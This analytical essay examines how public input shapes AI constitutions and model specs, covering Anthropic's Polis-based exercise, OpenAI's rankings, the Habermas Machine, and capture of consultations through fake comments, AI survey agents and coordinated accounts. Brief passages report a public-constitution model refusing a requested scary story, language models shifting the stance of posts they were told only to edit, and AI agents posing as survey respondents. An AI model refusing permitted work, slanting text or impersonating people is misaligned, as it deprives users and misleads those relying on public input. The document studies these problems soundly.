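In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to represent the United States by age, gender, income and geography. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in earlier trials had often submitted nonsense.

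Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The organizers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Moderators then removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275.

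The votes ranked these statements but did not determine how many to keep. The organizers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for its chatbot, Claude, and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had the same number of ideas. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

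### Group-aware consensus

The organizers scored statements by a Polis measure called group-aware consensus. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides them into groups. In this case it found two, with 708 and 386 members before the organizers removed invalid participants. A statement's score is the product of the groups' rates of agreement:

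score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

Each share is a smoothed estimate, so that a few votes cannot produce an extreme score. A common method adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement, which turns three agreements out of three votes into four out of five, or 80 percent. With hundreds of votes, smoothing makes almost no difference.

Suppose a group of 700 and a group of 300 vote on three statements.

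| Statement | Agreement in the group of 700 | Agreement in the group of 300 | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| s2 | 60% | 70% | 63% | 0.42 |
| s3 | 50% | 90% | 62% | 0.45 |

Overall agreement ranks the statements s1, s2, s3, and the product ranks them in reverse. Statement s1 has the most supporters, but only a fifth of the smaller group agrees with it, and the product penalizes this heavily. Huang and colleagues chose the product to help protect minorities from the "tyranny of the majority".

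This protection makes individuals' influence less equal. The product gives both groups the same weight, so a member of the smaller group has more influence than a member of the larger one. One more agreement with s2 raises its score by about 0.002 if it comes from the group of 300, but by only 0.001 if it comes from the group of 700.

In the 2023 exercise, the lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723. The score is the product of the shares of each group that agreed, so it cannot exceed the smaller share, and at least 72.3 percent of each group had to agree. If both groups agreed equally, each needed about 85 percent. Either group could keep a statement out if 28 percent of its members disagreed or passed. This rule is much stricter than a majority vote on each principle, and it favors leaving a principle out.

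However, leaving a principle out is not neutral. One rejected statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. A chatbot trained without either principle will still face questions where liberty and the common good conflict, and something other than the public's votes will determine its answers.

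The score also depends on how Polis draws the groups. Suppose 350 of the 700 people agree with s3 and the other 350 disagree. If Polis put these two halves in separate groups, the score of s3 would fall to nearly zero, and s3 would move from first place to last. Polis draws the groups using votes on all the statements, so people's votes on one statement can change the order of two others, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

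It is hard to tell how much the rule mattered in 2023. Most statements were not very divisive. Opinion on a typical statement was about as lopsided as 80 percent for, 5 percent against and the rest unsure, and any reasonable rule would accept a statement that nearly everyone in both groups likes. But the median score was 0.70, only slightly below the cutoff, so small differences decided which statements with scores near the middle got in. A different rule could have changed some of those selections.

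### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, and kept everything else the same. During training, a grader model picked which of two responses to a prompt better fitted a principle, and each model learned to give responses like the ones picked.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

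The models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful. They differed most clearly on a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about disability may explain why bias fell especially far in the disability category.

The harmlessness ratings are less clear. The two models differed by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, but they label the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table, so it is uncertain which model did better. Anthropic's earlier report on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, found no significant difference.

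When Huang and colleagues gave both models questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. They attribute this to the public model declining to answer more often. Participants may have wanted it to decline, since people can hold strong opinions and still prefer a chatbot to keep out of politics.

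None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted in its review of earlier work that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The votes therefore explain the public constitution's contents better than they explain the model's behavior.

### Principles approved one at a time

Each statement was included in the constitution based on its own score, so nothing ensured that the principles would be compatible. Under the public constitution, the model should be as helpful as possible, be as creative as possible, and choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who wanted a chatbot that wasn't scary may have been thinking of threatening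 behavior rather than ghost stories, but the vote didn't record which they meant.

Such conflicts can arise even when everybody approves of every principle. Suppose 1,000 people all want a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse to assist with crimes. Someone asks it how to open a locked door without a key. Half the participants would put helpfulness first, because most people who ask this have locked themselves out, and the other half would put caution first. Both principles get unanimous approval, as they would if all 1,000 wanted the chatbot to refuse. The discursive dilemma requires people to disagree about the principles, but this problem does not, because the votes don't record which principle people would put first.

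A list of principles can be unpopular as a whole even if each principle passes a high cutoff. Suppose there are eight principles, and a different eighth of each group objects to each one. Every principle then has 87.5 percent agreement in both groups and a score of 0.77, enough for a place in the 2023 constitution, but no participant accepts the whole list because everyone objects to one principle on it.

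Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model, and they acknowledge that such choices will need much more human input. They also gave the selected principles equal standing, although the top statement scored 0.96 and others only just passed the cutoff. If training uses each principle equally often, a topic's weight depends on how many principles mention it. The public constitution has separate principles about telling the truth, keeping to facts and avoiding misinformation, but only one about disability.

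Merging statements therefore affects the outcome as well as the length of the document. The organizers merged duplicates partly because some people may have submitted an idea without seeing that others already had. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion, and is not sure it made the right choice.

### Rankings of responses at OpenAI

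Another way to avoid judging principles in the abstract is to ask people about particular responses. OpenAI did this for its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably want different answers, ranking four responses to each prompt and explaining the ranking.

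OpenAI then had an AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, so part of the disagreement may come from how the Ranker applied it.

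OpenAI did not hold a vote on changes to the Model Spec. It drafted proposals in two ways:

- In the automated method, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the Ranker closer to the participants.
- In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and an AI model judged whether their written reasons supported each one.

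Staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt. OpenAI did not take the final versions back to the participants.

The automated method still contains an aggregation rule, because it needs a definition of "closer". If OpenAI counted the pairs of responses that the Ranker and the participants put in the same order, the method would resemble the Young-Kemeny rule, which also counts pairwise agreements. A count that pools all participants favors the larger group, just as overall agreement puts s1 first in the example with two groups.

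Such averages can also hide who disagrees. An 80 percent agreement rate could mean that each participant disagrees with a fifth of the Ranker's judgments, or that a fifth of participants disagree with all of them. The second case would be much more worrying for a company that wants its defaults to suit a wide public. OpenAI says it concentrated on preferences that participants shared and wants to study their disagreements in future work.

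LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content as a result. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI deferred changes on tailored political content and erotica. In its review, OpenAI considered risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. Participants had also judged responses in isolation, without weighing, for example, erotica against child safety.

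These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as instructions. A person can prefer a persuasive political message in one conversation and still object to a system that sends such messages to millions of voters. But the participants never had a chance to weigh that preference against that objection, so OpenAI made the judgment for them. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec.

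Public input has nonetheless influenced a document that governs a commercial product. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credited some changes to pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continued investment in such work. Anthropic's 2023 exercise was more of an experiment, since Claude itself then used a constitution that employees had curated. It is unclear how much of either company's current document comes from public input, or whether either ran a comparable exercise in 2026. Bachmann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a small number of people still typically make the important design choices in AI.

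### Giving each group a share of the list

Overall agreement and group-aware consensus both score each statement separately. A third approach is to choose the whole set of statements together, so that the set represents different groups in proportion to their size. This is a form of multi-winner voting, which Bachmann and colleagues suggest as a model for some collective decisions in AI development.

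Suppose the groups of 700 and 300 must choose ten principles from thirty statements.

| Statements | Agreement in the group of 700 | Agreement in the group of 300 | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten favored by the larger group | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Ten favored by the smaller group | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| Ten with moderate support in both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

Ranking statements by overall agreement selects all ten from the larger group's list and none from the smaller group's. Ranking them by the product selects the ten with moderate support in both groups, even though each of the larger group's favorites has more supporters. A proportional rule could select seven from the larger group's list and three from the smaller group's.

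Overall agreement favors the principles with the most supporters, while the product protects each group Polis has identified from principles that most of its members reject. Proportional selection gives any group that is large and united enough some of its own principles on the list, even if everyone else opposes them.

This last kind of protection suits a parliament better than an AI constitution. Seven members of one party and three of another can debate and vote on each decision, but a constitution with principles from both sides is used to train a single model. If one group wants the chatbot to discuss politics freely and the other wants it to stay silent, a proportional list may contain both instructions. Training would then push the model in both directions, and the vote would not have settled the conflict.

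Bachmann and colleagues also mention portioning, in which a group divides a fixed total among several alternatives. An organizer could use it to decide how often training applies each principle. Participants would then help set the principles' relative weights, but those weights still would not determine which principle should prevail in a particular case.

Participants' own statements may not include the best candidates, so generative social choice uses a language model to write new statements based on people's views. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method aims for a set of statements that together represent the population, without requiring any one of them to be common ground.

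Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core as the standard for a single statement that is common ground. Under this standard, a group can block an alternative if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. Smaller groups need a larger share. A group with 30 percent of the voters must prefer the same 70 percent or more of the alternatives, strictly exceeding 70 percent, to the one it wants to block. With ten drafts of a constitution, 300 of 1,000 people could block a draft if they all preferred the same eight others to it.

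The veto protects groups that Polis might not identify, because any set of voters who agree can use it. It also works for complete drafts, which would let people judge the principles in combination. But participants would have to read and compare long documents.

The proportional veto core differs from majority rule even when only a few voters dissent. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. The Schulze rule, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, chooses the insult if a slight majority prefers it. Under the proportional veto core, 2 percent of voters could block the insult by ranking the 99 neutral statements above it.

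But the strength of a veto depends on which alternatives are available. If the language model wrote 50 insults and 50 neutral statements, people who ranked all the insults below the neutral statements would need more than half the votes to block them. Chooi and colleagues recognize that the source of the alternatives must be broadly acceptable to voters. Their proposal therefore reduces the majority's power but gives considerable power to whoever chooses or trains the model that writes the statements.

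### Recounting the votes

Outsiders can use Anthropic's data to apply at least some other counting rules to the same votes. For example, they could rank the 275 statements by overall agreement, take enough of them to reach 95 ideas, and compare the list with the public constitution. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison.

Chooi and colleagues compared several rules using preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze rule and plurality sometimes chose statements that did poorly by the proportional veto standard. Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground usually did well, but they did worse when the model was poorly matched to the population. These results show that the choice of rule can matter, but they don't measure how much it mattered in 2023.

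Proportional rules would be harder to test on the 2023 votes, because they depend on which people approve the same statements. The average participant cast 34 votes. If those votes had been spread at random over the 275 statements, only about 15 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair. A recount would have to estimate the missing votes, so its result would depend partly on how they were estimated.

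For outsiders to run a full comparison, an organizer would have to publish:

- every participant's votes, including passes, without names, and a record of which statements each person saw
- the group each participant belonged to and the code that formed the groups
- the scoring formula, including any smoothing, and the reason for the cutoff
- the original statements behind each final principle
- how often training used each principle.

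For an exercise like OpenAI's, outsiders would need the participants' full rankings, the Ranker's rankings of the same responses, and the definition of agreement. They would also need every proposal that reached internal review, with the reason for accepting or rejecting it. OpenAI has released a dataset of the public's input, but no one can tell from rankings alone why a proposal failed.

Anthropic's release covers much of the first list. A recount using it could show which principles every plausible rule would select and which depended on the product. It would be much harder to find out whether the difference would change a chatbot's behavior, because someone would have to train a model on each version of the constitution. Anthropic was not sure that its own team could have done the training without close help from the method's original developers.

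## What organizers decide before the public votes

Recounting the votes under a different rule can show how much the result depended on the rule, but the votes are still about statements that someone else selected and edited. The organizer of a public-input process makes many such decisions, and each can change the result even if the public's views stay the same.

The first decision is what to ask. Suppose 40 of 100 participants want a chatbot to give its opinion on political questions, 35 want it to describe both sides, and 25 want it to decline to answer. If the organizers ask whether the chatbot should answer such questions, 75 say yes. A developer could cite that figure to support a chatbot that gives its opinions, even though 60 participants want something else. OpenAI made this decision when it chose the prompts for which participants ranked responses.

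Organizers next choose the sample. Anthropic's 2023 exercise included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it. If such people make up half the public, and 60 percent of them favor a principle but only 30 percent of other people do, the screened sample shows a majority for it even though only 45 percent of the public favors it.

People who start with the same opinions can end with different ones depending on which briefing they read. If 10 of the 25 people who want the chatbot to decline think it cannot describe both sides fairly, evidence that it can might change their minds. Describing both sides would then have 45 supporters and overtake giving an opinion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran a virtual citizens' assembly without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear.

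Starting statements put ideas on the ballot that participants might not have thought of. Huang and colleagues report that principles in Anthropic's own constitution directly inspired seven of the 21 starting statements in the 2023 exercise. They doubt this mattered much, since 275 statements remained after moderation and only early voters were especially likely to see the first 21. But early participants may have copied the subjects and style of the examples. The exercise cannot show how much of the overlap between the public's constitution and the company's came from the starting statements.

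Moderators then decide which contributions people can vote on. The 2023 organizers set their criteria in advance, which made it harder to remove a statement just because it was winning. Still, a statement that moderators reject as technically infeasible gets no votes, even if many people would have supported it.

How organizers merge similar statements and where they set the cut-off determine what fits on the final list. If three versions of one idea take up three of ten places, merging them frees two places for other ideas. The organizers in 2023 matched the length of their list to the company's constitution, so a longer constitution would have made room for more of the public's statements.

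Rewording can change what people agreed to. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the "most respectful" response, although someone who voted for the original may have wanted only ordinary politeness. *C3AI* left the finished public constitution out of its collection of principles because researchers had modified the wording, and used some of the participants' original statements instead.

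The organizer may also keep the right to reject proposals, as OpenAI did when its staff decided which ones to adopt. If the public approves ten proposals and a company adopts the five it likes, every adopted rule has public support, but the company has chosen the direction the rules take. Steingrüber and Baum warn that approaches of this kind may be "democratic in name only", depending on how the procedure turns people's input into norms.

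### Stable results from a fixed ballot

Adding one issue to a ballot can split a majority. Suppose 100 participants have these views:

| Participants | Political questions | Violent fiction | Issue they care about more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Stay neutral | Forbid | Politics |
| 25 | Stay neutral | Allow | Fiction |
| 40 | Give opinions | Allow | Politics |

In a vote on politics alone, neutrality wins by 60 to 40. The organizer then adds the issue of violent fiction and offers two draft constitutions. The first requires neutrality and forbids violent fiction, and the second lets the chatbot give opinions and allows violent fiction. The 25 in the middle row vote for the second draft because it allows violent fiction, and it wins by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about politics. A third draft that required neutrality and allowed violent fiction would beat both, but the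 organizer does not offer it.

If the organizer repeated this vote every year, the same draft would keep winning. The ballot would produce that stability, as committee rules do in a structure-induced equilibrium. In *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research*, Curato, Dryzek and colleagues (2017) name such rules and deliberation as the two ways to restore stability to democracy without a dictator. An observer who sees only a stable result cannot tell which of the two produced it. Getting the same result from repeated polls with the same questions and cut-off is therefore poor evidence that the public shares a view.

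### The Habermas Machine

An AI mediator gives its designers a new form of agenda control, because it writes the alternatives. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas. In their experiments, adults in the United Kingdom considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five. A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers vetted them. Each participant wrote a short opinion in private, without talking to the others, and the system turned these opinions into statements meant to express the group's common ground. Members ranked the statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked a revised set.

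Before members see any statements, the system simulates elections among them. One model writes candidate statements, and another, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the Schulze rule to combine these predictions, which keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. According to Chooi and colleagues, it runs four of these elections with 16 candidates each and keeps only the winners. Members therefore see four of the 64 statements the model writes. They rank those four, and the same rule picks the winner.

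The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. These mediators had some training but were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the humans', but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

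Agreement within groups also increased. The researchers measured it as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change, so the mediation, and not just exposure to other views, seems to have moved people.

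Any bias in the statements therefore matters. In the virtual assembly of 200 people, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 percent to a majority of 51 percent. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how often a group's statements leaned to one side and how its members' opinions moved. This is somewhat reassuring, but a comparison between groups could miss a lean shared by all of them.

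Critics have focused on the choice of candidate statements. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that the machine applies a voting rule to statements generated without an explicitly fair mechanism. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the original system did nothing to ensure diverse candidates beyond excluding exact duplicates. If none of the 64 candidates is acceptable to a minority, no voting rule can select one that is. Members did have one protection, since they also rated how strongly they endorsed each statement and could show that they disliked all four.

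Other critics question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussion organized around reaching consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. The developers concede that private mediation may give people less chance to build trust.

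To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, looking for agreement at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could inspect the statement at every level. But whoever assigns the seats would gain power. If each stage followed a majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the outcome, provided they were seated six to a table at six tables in each of six groups.

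### Whether model-written text shifts opinion

Recent tests suggest that AI systems often change the balance of a text, but there is weaker evidence that this changes what groups conclude. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. The models still tended to shift the posts' stance, for example in favor of gun control and against atheism.

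They then modeled how small shifts could accumulate. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and each person repeatedly averages an original opinion with what other people appear to think after the AI has edited their posts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, gives the original opinion a weight of 0.2, and sees edited posts that have moved a tenth of the way toward 1. A single edit changes 0.5 to 0.55. Opinion settles where

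x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1),

which gives x ≈ 0.64, so the final shift is almost three times as large as the first. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar amplification in simulations on real network data, but they did not observe it in a human group.

Summaries can also leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing public comments. On tariffs, the summaries were worse at representing people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Representation scores for this group were up to 0.08 lower than for everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is substantial because the models' overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. However, a trained model assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (about 0.48).

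A slanted text does not always sway its readers. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems repeatedly passed along a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Readers' ratings of its balance fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7, yet their support for hosting the speaker hardly differed. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that AI guidance before a group discussion did not affect how much people's opinions changed overall.

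Simulations have shown larger effects. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used AI agents to stand in for a real citizens' panel on the Shin-Kori nuclear plant. Reading summaries reduced the agents' support for resuming construction by up to 28 percentage points. But the simulated discussions did not reproduce the real panel's final opinion, so the figure is weak evidence of how people would react. The most direct way to measure a mediator's agenda power would be to give similar human groups differently slanted sets of statements and compare their decisions, which none of these tests did.

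### The case for structure

Organizers can reply that an unstructured process does not give the public more control. Somebody still has to choose the question, and when Huang and colleagues ran pilots with no starting statements, participants were often confused and made off-topic proposals.

They can add that framing is testable. An organizer could randomly give half the participants a different wording or briefing and publish both results. Discussion may also help. Curato and colleagues cite research by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson showing that conversations among citizens can weaken the influence of elite framing. This supports the organizers on outside messages, but participants may find it harder to resist a frame built into the ballot. In the example with two drafts, discussion could reveal that a majority prefers the third draft to each of the others, but nobody could vote for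 it.

### Who should control the agenda

Letting participants make proposals would solve that problem, since any of the 60 who favor neutrality could add the missing draft. Polis already lets participants do this, but open proposals shift power to whoever sorts them. Participants in the 2023 exercise submitted far more statements than any one person could judge. Organizers could publish every rejected statement with the reason for rejecting it and let participants appeal.

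Opposing parties could jointly approve the briefing and oversee moderation. Each would have a motive to catch material slanted toward the other. But they would have less reason to protect a view both disliked, and if each had a veto, they might remove anything controversial. Curato and colleagues mention independent facilitators and public proceedings as other limits on coercive power.

Parallel panels run by different organizers would better test whether the organizer mattered. If 62 percent of one random sample of 500 people supported a principle and 48 percent of another did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it rarely produces a gap of more than about six points. Agreement between the panels would be reassuring only if the organizers had made their choices independently. The groups in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly all discussed the same nine questions, but they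 also shared an organizer and an AI system. Using another company's model might not help much, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families.

Participants could also control the agenda directly, by choosing the questions or revising the drafts. In Tessler and colleagues' Habermas Machine experiments, groups preferred statements revised using members' criticisms to ones written without them, which is some evidence that revision is valuable. Criticism also raised the weight of minority opinions in the statements from 29 percent, equal to minorities' average share of members, to 36 percent. Participants' control was still limited, since the machine wrote every version. Fuller control would take more time, and someone would have to organize the first discussion of the agenda.

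A group might go further and choose the aggregation rule. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) examines Voting by Axioms, in which the group goes through an ordered list of conditions and applies the first one that leaves only one possible outcome. The order of the list can decide the result. Among the 100 raters whose rankings gave different results under RLHF and Nash learning, a majority preferred A to each other answer, but B won the Borda count. A wins if "choose the Condorcet winner" comes first on the list, and B wins if "choose the Borda winner" comes first.

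Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that following such conditions can produce a rule that violates them. Suppose people demand that a committee use one named procedure in emergencies and another at all other times. A single new procedure could give the same results in every case, but using it would always break the demand, because people cared about how the committee decided as well as what it chose. Conditions that concern only the procedure, or only which outcomes suit which preferences, avoid this problem.

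Voting on the rule also risks a regress, because that vote needs a rule too. Majority voting is a reasonable choice if there are only two rules to choose from, but somebody has to pick the two. The 100 raters would have to vote before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the 51 who want A would back pairwise majority and the other 49 would back the Borda count. The regress has to end with a decision that nobody voted on, such as the organizer's choice of the first ballot. The organizer can at least publish that decision before collecting any votes, so that nobody can change it to suit the result.

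## Strategic and coordinated capture of public input on AI

Publishing the counting rule in advance restrains the organizer, but it also shows everyone else how to exploit the rule. A company, party or government that wants a chatbot to behave a certain way can try to capture the process, which means passing off its own view as the public's.

Real participants can misreport what they want, an organized group can turn out in numbers far above its share of the public, and someone can invent participants. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers only misreporting, since it concerns whether a voter on a fixed list could gain from a false ballot. An organized group may vote sincerely and still distort the result because other people did not take part.

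Fake participants can distort the result even under a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie about what they want. In the town that adopts the median of three requests for school spending, 0, 3 and 6, the voter who wants 6 cannot gain by exaggerating. But if she registers two extra accounts that also ask for 6, the requests become 0, 3, 6, 6 and 6, and the median rises from 3 to 6.

### The net neutrality comments

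In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. Federal agencies must consider public comments before they change a rule, and the FCC received more than 22 million. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that an investigation by that office found that nearly 18 million were fake.

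| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | More than 8.5 million | Against |
| A 19-year-old student in California | More than 7.7 million | For |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | For |

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six companies to collect comments from real people by offering prizes such as gift cards, but they made up responses and attached people's names without their consent. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* adds that the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. The broadband companies said they wanted to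 give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* describes several kinds of evidence that exposed the fakes. The data scientist Jeff Kao grouped comments by wording and found 1.3 million that a computer had generated by swapping phrases in one template. Nearly 8 million others repeated a single sentence and used email addresses from a site that generates fake ones. The FCC also allowed bulk uploads, and its records showed who had made them. The consultancy Media Bridge, which denied any fraud, uploaded a batch of 1.9 million comments in which 94 percent of the email addresses had appeared in a single data breach. No other large uploader's batch overlapped with that breach by more than half. Some of the supposed commenters were dead. Fortune (2017) reported that the Attorney General's office set up a website where people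 could search for comments filed in their names, and Gizmodo counted 14 subpoenas that the office later issued.

Riker thought nobody could tell when manipulation had occurred. Investigators did detect it in this case, but the Attorney General's report came out in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. The fake comments also changed the apparent balance of opinion. The full count made the public look divided, but Kao estimated that 99.7 percent of the comments that were neither duplicates nor prewritten favored keeping the rules.

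Even the genuine comments were not a fair sample of opinion, because the comedian John Oliver had urged his viewers to write in. The commissioners voted three to two along party lines, so the comments may not have affected the decision.

### AI-written comments and survey answers

Looking for a shared template, which exposed 1.3 million comments in 2017, would work poorly now because a language model can word every comment differently. In June 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the plan seven to five.

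The authority's staff asked a small sample of the commenters whether they had sent or approved the messages. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and the AI's role is unclear. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region, so the campaign may have combined comments from real people it had mobilized with fabricated ones. California lawmakers asked for an investigation in 2026 (CleanTechnica, 2026).

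Other uses of AI are harder to condemn. Planning Magazine describes a British service that sends a citizen's objection to every housing project under review. Both the citizen and the objection are real, but a planning office that counts letters will overestimate how much effort people put into opposing each project.

Surveys have a similar problem, which matters for AI norms because Anthropic recruited the participants for its 2023 exercise through a survey company. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to AI agents, and to respondents on seven online platforms. They kept the five tests that AI agents often failed and people rarely did. One flagged unnaturally fast or even typing, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only an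 AI agent would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five was 2.4 percent in person and ranged on the platforms from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk service, though some who failed may have been people pasting in answers.

The suspect responses raised the Mechanical Turk average on a question about AI norms, which asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people surveyed in person. When Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and its difference from the in-person average was no longer statistically significant.

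One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that passed all four it attempted. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. But someone who wanted to change the result wouldn't need to make a profit, and fifty responses would cost them about $310, not counting the work of building the agent and opening the accounts.

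Real participants may also let a chatbot answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution* reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This does not prove that they used AI. But if people use a chatbot to answer a consultation on AI norms, some of the answers collected will be the chatbot's.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. Such a swarm could evade detectors, which usually look for accounts that behave too much alike. The warning is partly a projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says that nobody has yet proven fully autonomous swarms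 to be in wide use, and distinguishes them from sets of false personas that people direct. But a few dozen human-directed personas may be enough to capture a small consultation.

The FCC and California cases were not consultations on AI, but Schroeder and colleagues describe an apparent attempt to influence AI systems without going through any consultation. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit, seemingly so that developers' software will collect them as training data.

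### Fifty accounts in a two-group vote

Fifty coordinated accounts can have a large effect on group-aware consensus, the Polis measure that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. In the earlier example, groups of 700 and 300 voted on three statements, and s1 came last. Suppose the 50 accounts join, and the software treats them as a third group.

| Statement | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | 50 accounts | Product before | Product after | Overall agreement before | Overall agreement after |
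|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 90% | 20% | 95% | 0.18 | 0.171 | 69% | 70% |
| s2 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 0.42 | 0.021 | 63% | 60% |
| s3 | 50% | 90% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.023 | 62% | 59% |

The accounts make up less than 5 percent of participants, yet they move s1 from last place to first. The score of s1 falls slightly, but its rivals' scores fall further. The ranking by overall agreement stays the same.

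The attack works only if the software puts the 50 accounts in a group of their own. If it grouped them with the 700 people, who also like s1, the products would keep their original order. The accounts would therefore have to vote like one another, and unlike everyone else, on many other statements too.

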